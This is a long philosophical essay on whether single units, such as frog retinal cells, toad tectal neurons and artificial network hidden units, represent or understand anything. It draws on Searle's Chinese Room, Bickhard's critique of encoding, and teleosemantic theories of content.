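The systems reply, as Searle calls it, says that the man is only one part of the room, and that the whole system of man, rule book, notes and symbols understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and do the work in his head. The system would then be entirely inside him, and he still wouldn't know which symbol meant "hamburger". Someone might insist that a subsystem in him understands Chinese, but Searle says the only evidence for this is that he gives the right answers, and the example was meant to show that right answers aren't enough. If they were enough, Searle argues, the man's stomach might understand something too, since one can describe digestion as information processing.

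Copeland argues in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym* that Searle hasn't shown that the system doesn't understand, though he doesn't claim that it does. A company may have sold pyjamas to Korea even if its cleaner never has. Memorising the rules would help Searle only if a person could do everything that any part of them can do, and Copeland gives a counterexample. He imagines researchers who kidnap a man and install, on a small area of his cortex, a program that proves theorems in a branch of logic. The man watches the proofs appear on a screen and can't understand them, although a part of him is producing them.

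The philosopher David Cole gives another reason to think that Searle is wrong to look for the understanding in himself. If people outside asked in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers would not describe Searle's height or breakfast. So if running the program created someone who understood Chinese, that person would not be Searle, and Searle's inability to follow the conversation wouldn't show that no one understood it.

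In the brain simulator reply, other critics changed the program so that it reproduces the actual sequence of neuron firings in a Chinese speaker's brain as she reads the stories and answers the questions. Searle responds by having the man operate a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The man looks up which valves to open, and Chinese answers come out. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand anything, because the simulation copies only the pattern of the firing and leaves out the brain's power to cause mental states. Similarly, a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the argument now relies on our intuition that plumbing doesn't understand, rather than on what the man fails to understand.

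The same article describes a case in which Searle does the work of a single neuron. One of Otto's neurons fails, and surgeons install an artificial one beside it, which Searle controls by radio from his room. When neighbouring neurons stimulate it, a light comes on, Searle follows his rules, and the artificial neuron releases its transmitters as the old one did. Searle doesn't know why he is doing this, and presumably Otto understands as much as ever. The disease could then spread until Searle is operating every neuron. Zenon Pylyshyn said in 1980 of a similar case with computer chips that, on Searle's view, the patient would go on talking as before but would eventually stop meaning anything by it. Even if that is true, Searle's ignorance can't be the reason, because he was just as ignorant when he was running one neuron and Otto still understood.

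### The gym

In 1990 Searle extended the argument to neural networks. He imagined a "Chinese gym", a hall full of men who speak only English and who do the work of a network's units and connections. Copeland adds that the players hand each other plastic tokens, green for excitation and red for inhibition, and that the number of tokens represents the weight of a connection. Each player has a list of whom to give tokens to and how many, which he changes during training as a trainer shouts instructions.

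The player who stands in for ReLU(x1 − x2) gets a green token from one neighbour when the first input is on and a red token from another when the second is on. He passes tokens on only if he has a green one and no red one. This matches the unit's behaviour exactly, and nobody would expect him to learn any Chinese from it. Searle adds that the gym as a whole has no way to learn what the words mean either. One man working alone could compute anything the gym computes, so Searle thinks dividing the work among many people makes no difference.

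Churchland and Churchland agree with Searle that the original room doesn't understand Chinese, but they find his gym argument less convincing. They say that no single neuron understands English, although the whole brain does. They calculate that a fair simulation would take at least 10^14 people, more than the populations of 10,000 Earths, because a human brain has about 10^11 neurons with over 10^3 connections each. If anyone could assemble such a gym, with every pathway modelled on a human brain's, the Churchlands would expect it to think, though they admit that their theory of how brains work could be wrong.

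Copeland also argues that even if the gym doesn't understand Chinese, Searle can't conclude that the network it simulates also fails to understand it. Searle himself insists that a simulation can lack what the original has, so he would first have to show that the gym's simulation is close enough for the comparison to hold.

### From part to whole and back

Nobody in this dispute thinks that the component understands Chinese. They disagree about the whole system, and the component's ignorance doesn't settle that. Some properties carry over from parts to wholes. If no part of a machine weighs anything, for example, neither does the machine. But the inability to translate doesn't carry over, because the stadium translated a sentence and no student did. The man's ignorance would show that the room doesn't understand only if understanding were like weight in this respect. Searle can't say that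 it is, because he believes that the activity of neurons produces understanding in brains. He traces certain kinds of thirst to neurons firing in the hypothalamus, but it doesn't follow that any of those neurons is thirsty. He concedes that a big enough gym might have mental features that the people in it lack, but he says that computation wouldn't produce them. His case therefore depends on his third premise, which the man's ignorance at most illustrates.

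The reverse inference, from a whole that understands to parts that understand, also fails. When a person understands English, their neurons don't each understand part of it. If a large network understood Chinese, each of its units would still only add up its inputs and apply a threshold. So even impressive performance by a network isn't evidence that any one unit understands.

The room also helps separate understanding from representation. Suppose the rules have the man make a mark on scratch paper whenever the story contains the symbols for storming out, and the mark later leads him to hand back the symbol for "no". The mark carries information about the story, and the system uses it to answer correctly. On the strictest of Baker and colleagues' three levels, it represents something about the story. Yet the man who wrote it doesn't know there is a story. Searle would say that the mark represents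 nothing except to the people outside, since he holds that the symbols in a program "don't symbolize anything". But people who think the mark does represent something can still agree with him that the man doesn't understand the story.

Searle accepts that understanding comes in degrees. He understands stories in English, less well in French, still less in German, and not at all in Chinese. He adds in a note that understanding involves getting things right, whereas a belief can be false. A unit's output might represent an edge, or even misrepresent one, without the unit understanding edges at all, since the unit can only pass its output on.

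### Why a code needs someone who knows the letters

Searle exempts neurons from his argument because he thinks they have the right causal powers. Mark Bickhard, a philosopher at Lehigh University, makes an argument that applies to neurons too.

Bickhard's *Representational Content in Humans and Machines* starts with Morse code. Three dots stand in for S and three dashes for O, which is useful because a telegraph wire can carry dots and dashes but not letters. But three dots mean S only because people who already knew the letter assigned the dots to it, so the code gives existing content a new form. Bickhard calls anything that gets its content this way an encoding.

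Encodings can form chains, with X standing in for Y and Y for Z, but every chain has to end in an element that doesn't stand in for any other representation. Suppose that element is Z. If all representation is encoding, Z still has to get its content from a representation, and the only one left is Z itself. "Z represents whatever Z represents" gives Z no content, so X and Y, which were supposed to get their content from Z, have none either. Bickhard accepts that Morse code works, but concludes that the first representations can't have been encodings. There must have been first representations, because animals and people represent things now and at one time nothing did.

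A unit's output encodes what the unit did to its inputs. Someone who knows the function can decode a 1 from ReLU(x1 − x2), but learns only about two more numbers. To connect those numbers to the world, the reader must also know that they came from neighbouring points in a camera and that 1 meant bright. We can understand this because we already have the ideas of a camera and of brightness, but the network contains no reader with these ideas. The next unit applies its own rule to the 1 and produces another number. Adding layers extends this chain of translations without giving any number in it a meaning.

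Bickhard doesn't think a sensor at the start of the chain solves the problem. A sensor turns light into a current that corresponds to the light, but correspondences are everywhere and most represent nothing. Training doesn't solve the problem either. A trained network's activity corresponds reliably to certain classes of input, but the network hasn't learned that this correspondence exists or what its activity corresponds to. An observer who can see both the activity and the inputs supplies that knowledge, often without noticing.

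### Causes and uses

The usual answer is that the bottom level gets its content directly from the world. Searle's critics offered a version of this in the robot reply, which puts the computer in a robot with a camera and arms so that its symbols have some connection to real objects such as hamburgers. Searle responds by putting the man inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera and some that he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and still doesn't understand the symbols. Jerry Fodor objected that this shows only that a man in the robot's head is the wrong kind of causal link, and leaves open whether another kind would work. Fodor is right, since Searle again infers that the whole system lacks understanding because one part of it does.

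Causal theorists still have to rule out disjunctive contents like the camera unit's "edge or stuck sensor". Suppose a state responds to cows and also, on dark nights, to horses. Fodor later proposed that it means just "cow" if horses trigger it only because cows do, and not the other way round. Bickhard's counterexample is a poison that fits a cell receptor because it resembles the molecule that normally fits there. The poison's effect depends on the normal molecule's in the way Fodor describes, but the receptor doesn't represent anything.

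Other theorists appeal to use. They say a state represents whichever of the things it corresponds to explains what the system does next, or why evolution favoured it. Bickhard thinks an observer can learn from this which correspondence matters, but the system can't.

That complaint depends on the strong requirement that a state can represent what it corresponds to, for a system, only if the system knows what that is. Causal theorists can reject this requirement because, on their view, the causal link itself gives the state its content. The system doesn't need a second representation of the link, just as people can talk about cows without a theory of how the word "cow" refers to them. Knowing what one's own states stand for seems closer to understanding than to representing. If so, Bickhard has a good argument that translation alone never produces understanding, but a weaker one that it never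 produces representation.

### Predictions that can fail

Bickhard's own account, which he calls interactivism, starts with a system that acts on its surroundings and ends up in one of two internal states, A or B, depending on what it meets. The two states sort surroundings into two kinds, but neither state has content yet. If the system also has a goal and two procedures for reaching it, and A triggers the first procedure and B the second, then state A amounts to a prediction that the first procedure will work here. If the procedure fails, the prediction was false, and the failure is an event inside the system that can make it try something else or start learning. So that the goal does not itself have to be represented, Bickhard treats it as a switch that stays on until some internal condition is met, like the metal strip in a thermostat.

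On Bickhard's account, the content of a representation is what the system could do next and what would result. Seeing a glass involves anticipating that one could drink from it or throw it. An object is a pattern of such possibilities that persists when someone moves the object or walks around it, but not when someone burns it. To account for numbers, which can't be physically handled, Bickhard adds higher levels of the system that interact with the lower ones.

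By this standard, ReLU(x1 − x2) sorts its inputs but represents nothing, and Bickhard says much the same of sensors and trained networks. But suppose that an output of 1 makes a robot's hand close, and that a touch sensor in the fingers registers whether the hand has caught anything. The 1 now contributes to a prediction that there is something to grasp. If the camera's sensor is stuck and the hand closes on nothing, the robot can detect the mistake without an outside observer. The unit's arithmetic is unchanged, but the unit is now part of a loop that runs from the camera through the hand to the fingers, and the whole loop makes the prediction.

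Bickhard's own account may not meet the requirement he imposes on others. The robot switches to another procedure when its fingers signal failure, but it doesn't know that the 1 is a prediction or that the signal means failure. If switching is enough, theorists of use can fairly ask why their systems needed to know about correspondences. Unlike them, Bickhard also requires that the system be able to detect its own errors, but that may be too strict. A person can be wrong about a distant star and die without any chance of finding out. Bickhard could reply that such a belief belongs to a large web of predictions, many of which the person could have tested. A single unit has no such web, so on his account it can help represent something only as part of a larger system.

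## The frog's retinal cell that responds to small moving objects

A frog catching an insect completes the same kind of loop as Bickhard's robot hand. Cells in its retina fire, the frog snaps, and its mouth closes on food or on something else. One type of retinal cell fires when a small dark object moves into view and hardly responds to anything else. This cell has become the standard example in arguments about what a single unit represents.

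Jerome Lettvin, Humberto Maturana, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the cell in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959). In 1943, McCulloch and Pitts had proposed the threshold unit from which artificial neurons descend.

### Recordings from the optic nerve

Earlier physiologists had mostly studied retinal cells by switching small spots of light on and off. H. K. Hartline had found three types in the frog this way: cells that fire when a spot appears, cells that fire when it disappears, and cells that fire briefly at both. Lettvin and colleagues suspected that such tests could mislead. They compared a fibre in the optic nerve to a man who watches the clouds and reports to a weather station in code. Flashing lights at him would reveal little of the code, because its words stand for kinds of cloud. So they set out to show frogs a wide range of things, including objects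 they would eat or flee from and geometrical figures.

A frog has about half a million retinal ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Each cell receives signals from many thousands of light receptors, through intermediate cells, and sends a single train of impulses to the brain. Its receptive field is the area within which changes in light make it respond.

The experimenters laid a leopard frog on a cork platform under a moist cloth to keep it still. They opened a small flap of bone and placed a fine metal electrode either in the optic nerve or in the tectum, the part of the midbrain where most of the nerve's fibres end. They put a grey aluminium hemisphere, 14 inches across, in front of the eye and moved objects over its inner surface with a magnet behind it. They found four main classes of fibre.

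| Class | What makes it fire | Width of receptive field | Speed of impulses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast detectors | A sharp edge, moving or still | about 2° | 0.2–0.5 m/s |
| Net convexity detectors | A small dark object that moves into the field | about 7° | 0.2–0.5 m/s |
| Moving-edge detectors | Any edge, but only while it moves | about 12° | about 2 m/s |
| Net dimming detectors | A fall in the amount of light | about 15° | about 10 m/s |

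Each class of fibre ends in its own layer of the tectum. Each layer contains a complete map of the retina, and the four maps line up. The experimenters cut the optic nerve in a few frogs, and about three months later the fibres had grown back to the right places in the right layers. Lettvin and colleagues thought the arrangement was genetically built in.

### What drives the convexity cells

The second class, the convexity cells, impressed the experimenters most. A convexity cell responds to an object up to about 3° wide that crosses its field, and if the object stops inside the field, the cell keeps firing for a long time. It does not respond to the straight edge of a large dark shape, or when someone turns the room lights on or off. When the experimenters moved an 8° square through a 7° field, the cell stayed silent if an edge came first but responded well if a corner did. The response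 to a moving object was strongest when the object was about half as wide as the field. Objects lighter than the background had almost no effect, and a dark disc with blurred edges produced a much weaker response than a slightly grey disc with sharp ones.

The cell responds only when the object moves relative to the background. It did not respond when the experimenters waved a large colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's point of view, in front of the eye. When they used a magnet to move a fly-sized object across the photograph, the cell responded strongly. When they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together, it stopped responding.

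A convexity cell is therefore more complicated than ReLU(x1 − x2), and it has a kind of memory. If an object has stopped in its field and the light goes out for a tenth of a second, the cell stops firing and does not start again when the light returns, although the object is still there. Lettvin and colleagues also found fibres from the brain back to the retina, which seemed to alter the ganglion cells' sensitivity. The cell might still compute a fixed function, but only if its inputs include the recent past and signals from the brain.

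Lettvin and colleagues wrote that they were tempted to call these cells "bug perceivers", and asked whether anyone could better describe a system for detecting a bug within reach. They also proposed a more cautious rule, that a fibre measures how much a stimulus has of whatever quality excites the fibre most. The two descriptions have different implications when a frog snaps at a lead pellet rolling past. If the cell perceives bugs, it has made a mistake, but if it measures small, dark, moving convexity, the measurement is correct because the pellet has plenty of that quality. Their experiment showed what makes the cell fire but couldn't decide between the two descriptions, partly because the frogs lay still, and it didn't show what the firing leads a frog to do.

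### Where a toad recognises prey

Jörg-Peter Ewert spent decades studying that second question in the common toad. His main stimulus was a black stripe moving against a white background. Toads treat the stripe as prey when it moves lengthwise, like a worm, but mostly don't when it moves sideways. Ewert's laboratory called the sideways-moving stripe an "antiworm".

Ewert, Borchers and Wietersheim (1978), in *Question of Prey Feature Detectors*, looked for cells that make the same distinction. They started from a small square with 2.5 mm sides and lengthened it in steps, up to ten times, either along the direction of movement or across it. They counted how often each of 20 toads turned towards the stimulus, and compared this with the firing of cells in the retina and in two brain regions that receive its signals. If R_W is the response to a worm-like stripe and R_A the response to the matching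 antiworm, then

D = (R_W − R_A) / (R_W + R_A)

measures how well the toad or the cell tells them apart. D is 1 if only the worm produces a response, 0 if both produce the same response, and −1 if only the antiworm does.

For worm-like stripes, the firing of every class of cell correlated with the toads' behaviour at about 0.9. For antiworms, the correlations differed more between classes. One class in the tectum, T5(2), still reached 0.9. The best retinal class, R2, which corresponds most closely to the frog's convexity cells, reached 0.8, and the others ranged from 0.2 to 0.5. The gap between 0.8 and 0.9 is small, given that it is based on five stripe lengths and 10 to 18 cells of each class, and no cell responded to only one shape.

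Later experiments make a stronger case for the tectum. Ewert's *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* describes recordings from freely moving toads. When a worm-like stripe entered a T5(2) cell's receptive field, the cell's firing rose sharply, and just after the peak the toad turned towards the stripe. An antiworm produced one or two impulses, and the toad stayed still. Electrical stimulation of the tectum near these cells made toads turn or snap with no prey present.

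Ewert attributes the cells' selectivity to excitation from within the tectum and inhibition from a neighbouring region, the pretectal thalamus, which responds strongly to objects that extend across their direction of movement. The arrangement resembles ReLU(x1 − x2), where x1 is the excitation and x2 the inhibition. After Ewert's group destroyed the pretectal region, the T5(2) cells responded strongly to both worms and antiworms, and the toads treated any moving object as prey.

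These results show that prey recognition happens beyond the retina, at least in toads. They may not apply in detail to Lettvin's frogs, since Ewert found that the preference for worms over antiworms varies between species and is weakest in water frogs. They still matter for the philosophy, because philosophers usually discuss "the frog's fly detector" without saying whether they mean a retinal cell or a tectal one. A tectal cell's firing comes much closer to being the decision to snap than a retinal cell's firing, which contributes to that decision. Ewert calls the tectal cells prey detectors because their output reflects the probability that a stimulus belongs to the toad's category of prey.

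### Fly, food, dark thing or retinal pattern

If some signal in the frog's retina or tectum has content, there are at least four candidates for what it represents. A passing fly fits all of them, but other causes of the signal fit only some.

| What sets off the signal | "Fly" | "Frog food" | "Small dark moving thing" | "Small dark moving pattern on the retina" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | right | right | right | right |
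| An edible beetle | wrong | right | right | right |
| A rolling lead pellet | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| A dark spot that an optical instrument projects into the eye | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |
| A stray electrical pulse in the nerve | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, following Fodor, explains why the simplest theory of content fails. On that theory, a signal represents whatever causes it, so if flies and pellets both cause the signal, it means "fly or pellet" and neither cause can count as an error. This is called the disjunction problem, and the camera unit's "edge or stuck sensor" is another example. The problem affects thought as well as perception. If hearing about a friend's dog makes someone think of their childhood cat, the simple theory implies that the thought is about cats or talk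 of dogs.

Counting only what causes the signal under good conditions would not exclude the pellet, because a healthy frog in perfect light will still snap at it. The restriction does work when someone mistakes crumpled paper for a cat at dusk, since better light would prevent the mistake. We could stipulate that good conditions rule out pellets, but then we would have decided what the signal means before applying the theory.

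Teleosemantics starts from the fact that biological functions allow for failure. The pineal gland's function is to secrete melatonin, and a damaged gland that secretes none still has that function. On the usual account, a trait's function is whatever its ancestors did that led natural selection to favour it. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so that is their function. If representing something is a function, a signal can fail at it. The main versions of teleosemantics disagree about which function matters.

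### Dretske and the magnetic bacteria

For Fred Dretske, one state indicates another if, given the background conditions, the first never occurs without the second. A doorbell's ringing indicates that someone is at the door, as long as nothing else in the neighbourhood rings doorbells. A state cannot indicate something falsely, because if squirrels learn to ring the bell, its ringing no longer indicates a visitor. To allow for error, Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, since it can keep that function even when it fails to indicate anything.

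Dretske looked for what he called "nature's way of making a mistake" in certain ocean bacteria that oxygen harms. They contain tiny magnets, which line up with the earth's magnetic field and so direct them downwards, into sediment with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim upwards and die. Dretske saw that whether this is misrepresentation depends on how we describe the magnets' function. They misrepresent if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, because they still line up with that field after the bar magnet changes it. Evolution favoured the magnets for indicating where there is little oxygen by indicating the field's direction, so the history seems to support both descriptions.

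The pellet raises the same difficulty, because the frog's cell may have the function of indicating food, or of indicating small dark moving things and, through them, food. On this version of the theory, there is no definite answer to whether the pellet causes an error. Dretske's solution at the time was to require that the creature be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing. He later dropped this requirement as a condition for having content at all. The requirement would have excluded many inborn responses, including the toad's preference for worm-like objects, which Ewert found in young toads that had never caught prey.

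A more basic objection is that natural selection can favour a cell for indicating food only if the cell did indicate food during that selection. On Dretske's strict definition, the signal must then never have occurred without food throughout that period, but frogs have presumably always snapped at the occasional drifting seed. A looser definition would avoid the problem, but Dretske had argued against one.

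Fodor argued that the problem affects every theory based on selection. If nearly all the small dark moving things in a pond are flies, then snapping at small dark moving things is as useful as snapping at flies, and selection doesn't favor one over the other. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. The heart, for example, was selected for pumping blood and not for the thumping sound it makes, because only the pumping helped animals survive. Karen Neander pointed out that this reply is correct but doesn't go far enough. The frog's detector responded to small dark moving things, which helped the frog catch them, feed itself and reproduce. Each of these steps contributed to selection, so none is a side effect like the thumping, and we still need a reason to choose one of them.

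### Millikan and what the prey-catching system needs

Ruth Millikan determines what a signal represents by looking at its consumer. David Papineau, who developed a related theory, illustrates the idea in *Teleosemantics* with monkeys' alarm calls. The listeners run into trees at one call, look up at a second and look down at a third. Each response would help them survive one kind of danger, so the calls represent leopards, eagles and snakes respectively.

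In the frog, the consumer is the system that controls prey-catching. For Millikan, the signal's meaning depends on what had to be true on the past occasions when this system's use of the signal led selection to favour the system. There had to be food where the frog snapped, because a snap at anything else didn't feed it. The signal therefore means roughly "there's frog food". The signal need not have been reliable, since food had to be there only often enough for selection to favour snapping in response to it.

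On this view, the pellet does cause an error, because the signal is false even though no part of the frog has malfunctioned. The retinal cells responded as they always do, and the tongue did what it should do when the signal occurs. Someone who recorded only from the cell would find nothing wrong, because the error is that the signal occurred without the condition the prey-catching system needed.

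Critics argue that this method gives the wrong contents. An ancestral frog could have come to harm by snapping at an infected fly, or at a healthy one with a crow nearby. If the content includes everything that a successful snap required, it seems to become "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Gravity and oxygen were also necessary, but Millikan excludes them because she counts only conditions that vary along with the signal.

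Paul Pietroski raises a related objection with a story about the kimu, animals that are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs when they see red. They enjoy this state, so they climb the nearest hill every morning to see the sunrise. The climb keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means something like "fewer snorf this way" and doesn't represent red. Yet if someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, these kimu would run towards it, and they might not recognise a snorf if they met one.

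Millikan accepts this result. She says that what causes a representation can differ from what it represents, since otherwise no animal could represent food as food, because nobody can see that something is nutritious. This is a fair point about animals in general but less convincing about early vision. In *How Frogs See the World*, Peter Schulte suggests testing theories of content by whether the contents they assign fit our best scientific explanations of what animals do, rather than by intuition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he and Neander both think Millikan's theory does badly on such a test, because vision scientists explain how a visual system gets from visible features to anything invisible. Ewert's experiments support them, because he could predict how a toad would respond to a cardboard stripe, which has no food value, from the stripe's length, width and direction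 of movement.

Millikan's answer also fits some cells better than others. The T5(2) cells send fibres towards the nerve cells that control the jaw and tongue, so a prey-catching system consumes their signals fairly directly. A retinal cell's signal goes first to cells that combine it with other signals, and a toad may stay still when the retinal cell fires. Identifying the consumer doesn't by itself settle what the signal represents, because we could describe the system that turns the frog's head as turning it towards food or towards small dark moving things. Millikan therefore has to rely on her account of what past success required.

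Millikan returned to the example in *Teleosemantics and the Frogs* (2024). She complains that an oversized literature about one signal in the optic nerve has passed on a simplistic picture of her position. She also resists the assumption behind much of that literature that teleosemantics is plausible only if it gives the signal one determinate content.

### Neander and what the visual system responds to

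Neander starts from the visual system that produces the signal. In her view, its function is to respond to certain things by entering certain states, and each state represents what is supposed to cause it. A frog's visual system has never been sensitive to nutrition, since a nutritious object and a worthless one affect it in the same way if they look and move alike. Selection therefore can't have favoured sensitivity to nutrition. It could favour the response to small, dark, moving things, so that is what the signal represents. Such things were usually edible, which explains why the response was useful, but their edibility isn't part of the content.

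The pattern on the retina is harder to rule out as what the cell represents, because the visual system does respond to it. Neander adds a second condition. Suppose selection favoured the system for responding both to an object, C, and to a nearer cause, P, such as the pattern of light C produces. The state represents C if selection favoured responding to P as a means of responding to C, and not the other way round. Frogs meet this condition because they respond to retinal patterns in order to respond to objects.

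On Neander's account, a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen it correctly, and the failure is in the snap, whose function is to feed the frog. Toads fail in a similar way when the prey is lighter than its background. A toad snaps at the front end of a black worm-like stripe but at the rear end of a white one, which it usually misses. Ewert traces this to cells that respond to darkening, which happens at the front of a black stripe and the back of a white one. The cells are therefore responding to a real change in the light even when the toad misses.

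Neander's account allows visual errors. A frog with a damaged thalamus may try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own limbs, and then its visual system has produced the signal in response to something large. The worry is that errors occur only when something inside the frog has gone wrong. If we infer the content from what activates a healthy cell, we come close to choosing a content that makes the cell accurate, which was the danger with Akins's skin receptors. Neander can answer that the content depends on what past cells responded to when selection favoured them, so a healthy cell could still be wrong about something new. For example, the optical instrument in the table would make a healthy frog see an object that wasn't there.

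This answer assumes that the second condition succeeds in placing the content outside the eye. Schulte has proposed a stricter test, that a perceptual state is about an object rather than a retinal pattern only if a constancy mechanism produced it. *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* objects that he gives no argument for restricting content in this way. If Schulte is right, only the tectal cells in Ewert's work would have signals about objects. In freely moving toads, these cells responded to an object's actual size, while the retinal cells responded to its visual angle, which shrinks as the object moves away. This would still leave open whether size constancy also makes the tectal response perception rather than just registration.

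Neander's answer seems the best of these for a retinal cell, because it agrees with how scientists explain what the cell does. It applies to simple perceptual states but can't fully explain thoughts about tomorrow, because tomorrow doesn't cause those thoughts.

Papineau thinks content may be indeterminate in creatures without separate beliefs and desires, and Dennett also finds indeterminacy harmless. Such indeterminacy is easier to accept for a frog than for people, who can think about flies without thinking about food. Bergman (2021) treats a theory's failure to assign a unique content as a problem, and finds it mostly in the simpler versions of teleosemantics.

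### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor wanted a theory of content that didn't depend on selection. He proposed that horses on a dark night produce the thought "cow" only because cows do. If cows stopped producing it, the horses would stop too, but if people got better at recognising horses, cows would still produce it. Fodor called this one-way relation asymmetric dependence, and Bickhard tried to refute the proposal with the poison example.

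We can apply this to the frog by imagining that one link breaks at a time. If all flies turned pale, they would no longer set off a convexity cell against a light background, but dark pellets still would. If small dark moving things in general stopped setting it off, neither flies nor pellets would set it off. So the cell's links to flies and pellets both depend on its link to small dark moving things, which doesn't depend on either of them. Therefore, as Neander also holds, the cell's signal means "small dark moving thing" and the pellet causes no error.

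But the same procedure can go a step further. In thick fog, small dark moving things would no longer set off the cell, though a dark moving pattern on the retina still would. If the retinal pattern stopped having its effect, nothing outside the eye could set off the cell either. The signal therefore seems to mean only "dark pattern on the retina". For a thought about cows, Fodor can answer that people recognise cows from any angle, by their sound or from a friend's report, so the thought doesn't depend on a fixed set of retinal patterns. This answer is of little use for a retinal cell, which responds to a limited range of patterns. If the cell's signal means only that there is a dark pattern on the retina, it could be wrong only because of something like a stray pulse in the nerve.

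Fodor's asymmetric dependence theory also seems to rely on functions. It applies to perceivers who are "intact", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes seems to mean that their parts are working properly. If working properly means doing what selection favoured those parts for, then the theory is a version of teleosemantics.

### Can a cell's history do any work?

Dretske, Millikan and Neander make content depend on what happened to earlier frogs. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, follow Bickhard in objecting that this history is outside the animal and so can't cause anything inside it. They compare the frog's cell to a row of falling dominoes. To explain why the third tile falls, we need to mention only the second, and saying that the second represents the first adds nothing. Similarly, the cell's impulses make the tongue move whether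 or not such impulses helped earlier frogs catch flies, so a frog that formed by accident, with no ancestors, would snap in the same way.

They also repeat Bickhard's complaint that only an outside observer could know about the link between the signal and flies. Defenders of teleosemantics can answer, as causal theorists did, that the history gives the signal its content whether or not anyone knows that history.

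The causal objection is harder to dismiss, and it is right that a frog's evolutionary history doesn't trigger the snap. But that history explains why frogs have a cell wired in this way and why its firing leads to a snap rather than a leap for cover, which the impulses don't explain. Rama (2024), in *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics*, considers whether this confuses two kinds of explanation, since evolution can explain how a mechanism came to exist but not how it works now. Rama argues that any teleosemantic theory also needs an account of the present properties that make a system represent things.

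One reply is that a classification can depend on history and still be useful to science. A burn is sunburn only if the sun caused it, even though a lamp could produce the same blisters. Biologists classify kidneys partly by descent and function, so a kidney that has stopped filtering blood still counts as a kidney. It wouldn't if they went only by what an organ can do now. Content might be similar. Calling the signal false when a frog swallows a pellet classifies the event as a failure of something that exists because it has often succeeded. It doesn't add a cause to the explanation of why the frog swallowed the pellet.

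This reply defends historical content as a way of classifying signals but drops the claim that content helps to move the frog's tongue. That is too little for anyone who, like Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya, thinks that representing must affect what a system does next. They also share Bickhard's requirement that the system be able to detect its own errors. A person who mistakes a rope for a snake can look again, whereas a feedforward network that classifies a young face with painted wrinkles as old has, by its own standards, only detected wrinkles.

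Toads may have a weak form of the capacity to discover their own errors. If an experimenter repeatedly shows a toad the same worm-like dummy, the toad eventually stops responding, and a dummy of the same size with different markings can fully restore the response. This may be only habituation, with no recognition of a mistake. Ewert found that it involves a region of the toad's forebrain, far from the retina. Nobody has shown that a retinal cell receives any signal that distinguishes a pellet from food, so if making an error requires the capacity to discover it, only the animal can make the error.

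## The hidden unit and the firing pin: is responding to something enough?

Biologists had to infer from experiments what the rest of the frog's brain does with the cell's signal. In an artificial network, researchers can look up every weight and record from every unit at once. Even so, many who studied the networks of the 1980s treated units much as physiologists treat nerve cells. They found what excited a unit most and said that the unit represented it.

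### Naming units by what excites them

Geoffrey Hinton explains that the most common kind of artificial network has three layers. Input units take in the raw data and connect to a layer of hidden units, which connect to the output units. The designers decide what the input and output units stand for, but not what the hidden units stand for. The hidden units' weights come from training. In back-propagation, the training method that Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published in 1986, a program compares the network's output with the correct answer. It then passes the error backwards through the layers and adjusts each weight to reduce the error.

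*Neural Representation and Neural Computation* (Churchland and Sejnowski, 1990) describes how researchers examined the hidden units of NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text. Each input unit stands for a letter, and each output unit for a feature of a speech sound, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate. The network has 80 hidden units between them. The researchers averaged each hidden unit's activity for each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as "c" pronounced as "k". Typically, about 15 hidden units were highly active for a given pairing, and the rest had little or no activity.

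The 80 averages for a pairing fix a point in an 80-dimensional space, and pairings with nearby points have similar codes. The vowels formed one cluster and the consonants another, and "p" and "b" lay close together, though nobody had programmed this. When the researchers trained the network again from different random weights, similar clusters appeared, but the individual units responded quite differently. Churchland and Sejnowski think this suggests that a single unit codes information only in relation to the others in its group.

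People still label hidden units one at a time. According to Facchin's *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, they usually say that a unit represents whichever small feature of the input drives its activity most.

### A network that recovers shape from shading

This way of labelling units came from neuroscience. In 1962 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that single cells in a cat's visual cortex respond better to bars and edges at a particular angle than to spots of light. Scientists widely assumed that these cells detect the boundaries of objects. Churchland and Sejnowski find this puzzling. Most cells in the visual cortex respond best to bars or slits at some angle, but boundaries take up little of a typical image, so if the cells only detected boundaries, only a small fraction of them would be useful at any moment. Shading on the surfaces between boundaries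 also partially activates the cells, and the brain might use that.

Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, trained a network to work out how a surface curves from a grey picture of it. At any point, a surface may bend sharply in one direction and gently in another. The greatest and least amounts of bending are the principal curvatures, κ1 and κ2, and their directions are at right angles. In a direction at an angle θ from the first, the curvature is

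κ(θ) = κ1 cos²θ + κ2 sin²θ.

On a pipe with a radius of 5 cm, the curvature is 1/5 per centimetre around the pipe, 0 along it and 1/10 at 45 degrees. Two numbers and a direction therefore describe how the surface bends at each point.

Recovering a surface's curvatures from a picture is difficult because brightness also depends on where the light comes from, how much of it the material reflects and which way the surface faces. The network had 122 input units, 27 hidden units and 24 output units. The input units responded to small spots lighter or darker than their surroundings, like cells on the route from the eye to the cortex. The output units together gave the two curvatures and the direction of the greater one. After training on many pictures of simple curved surfaces, the network gave the right curvatures whatever the direction of the light.

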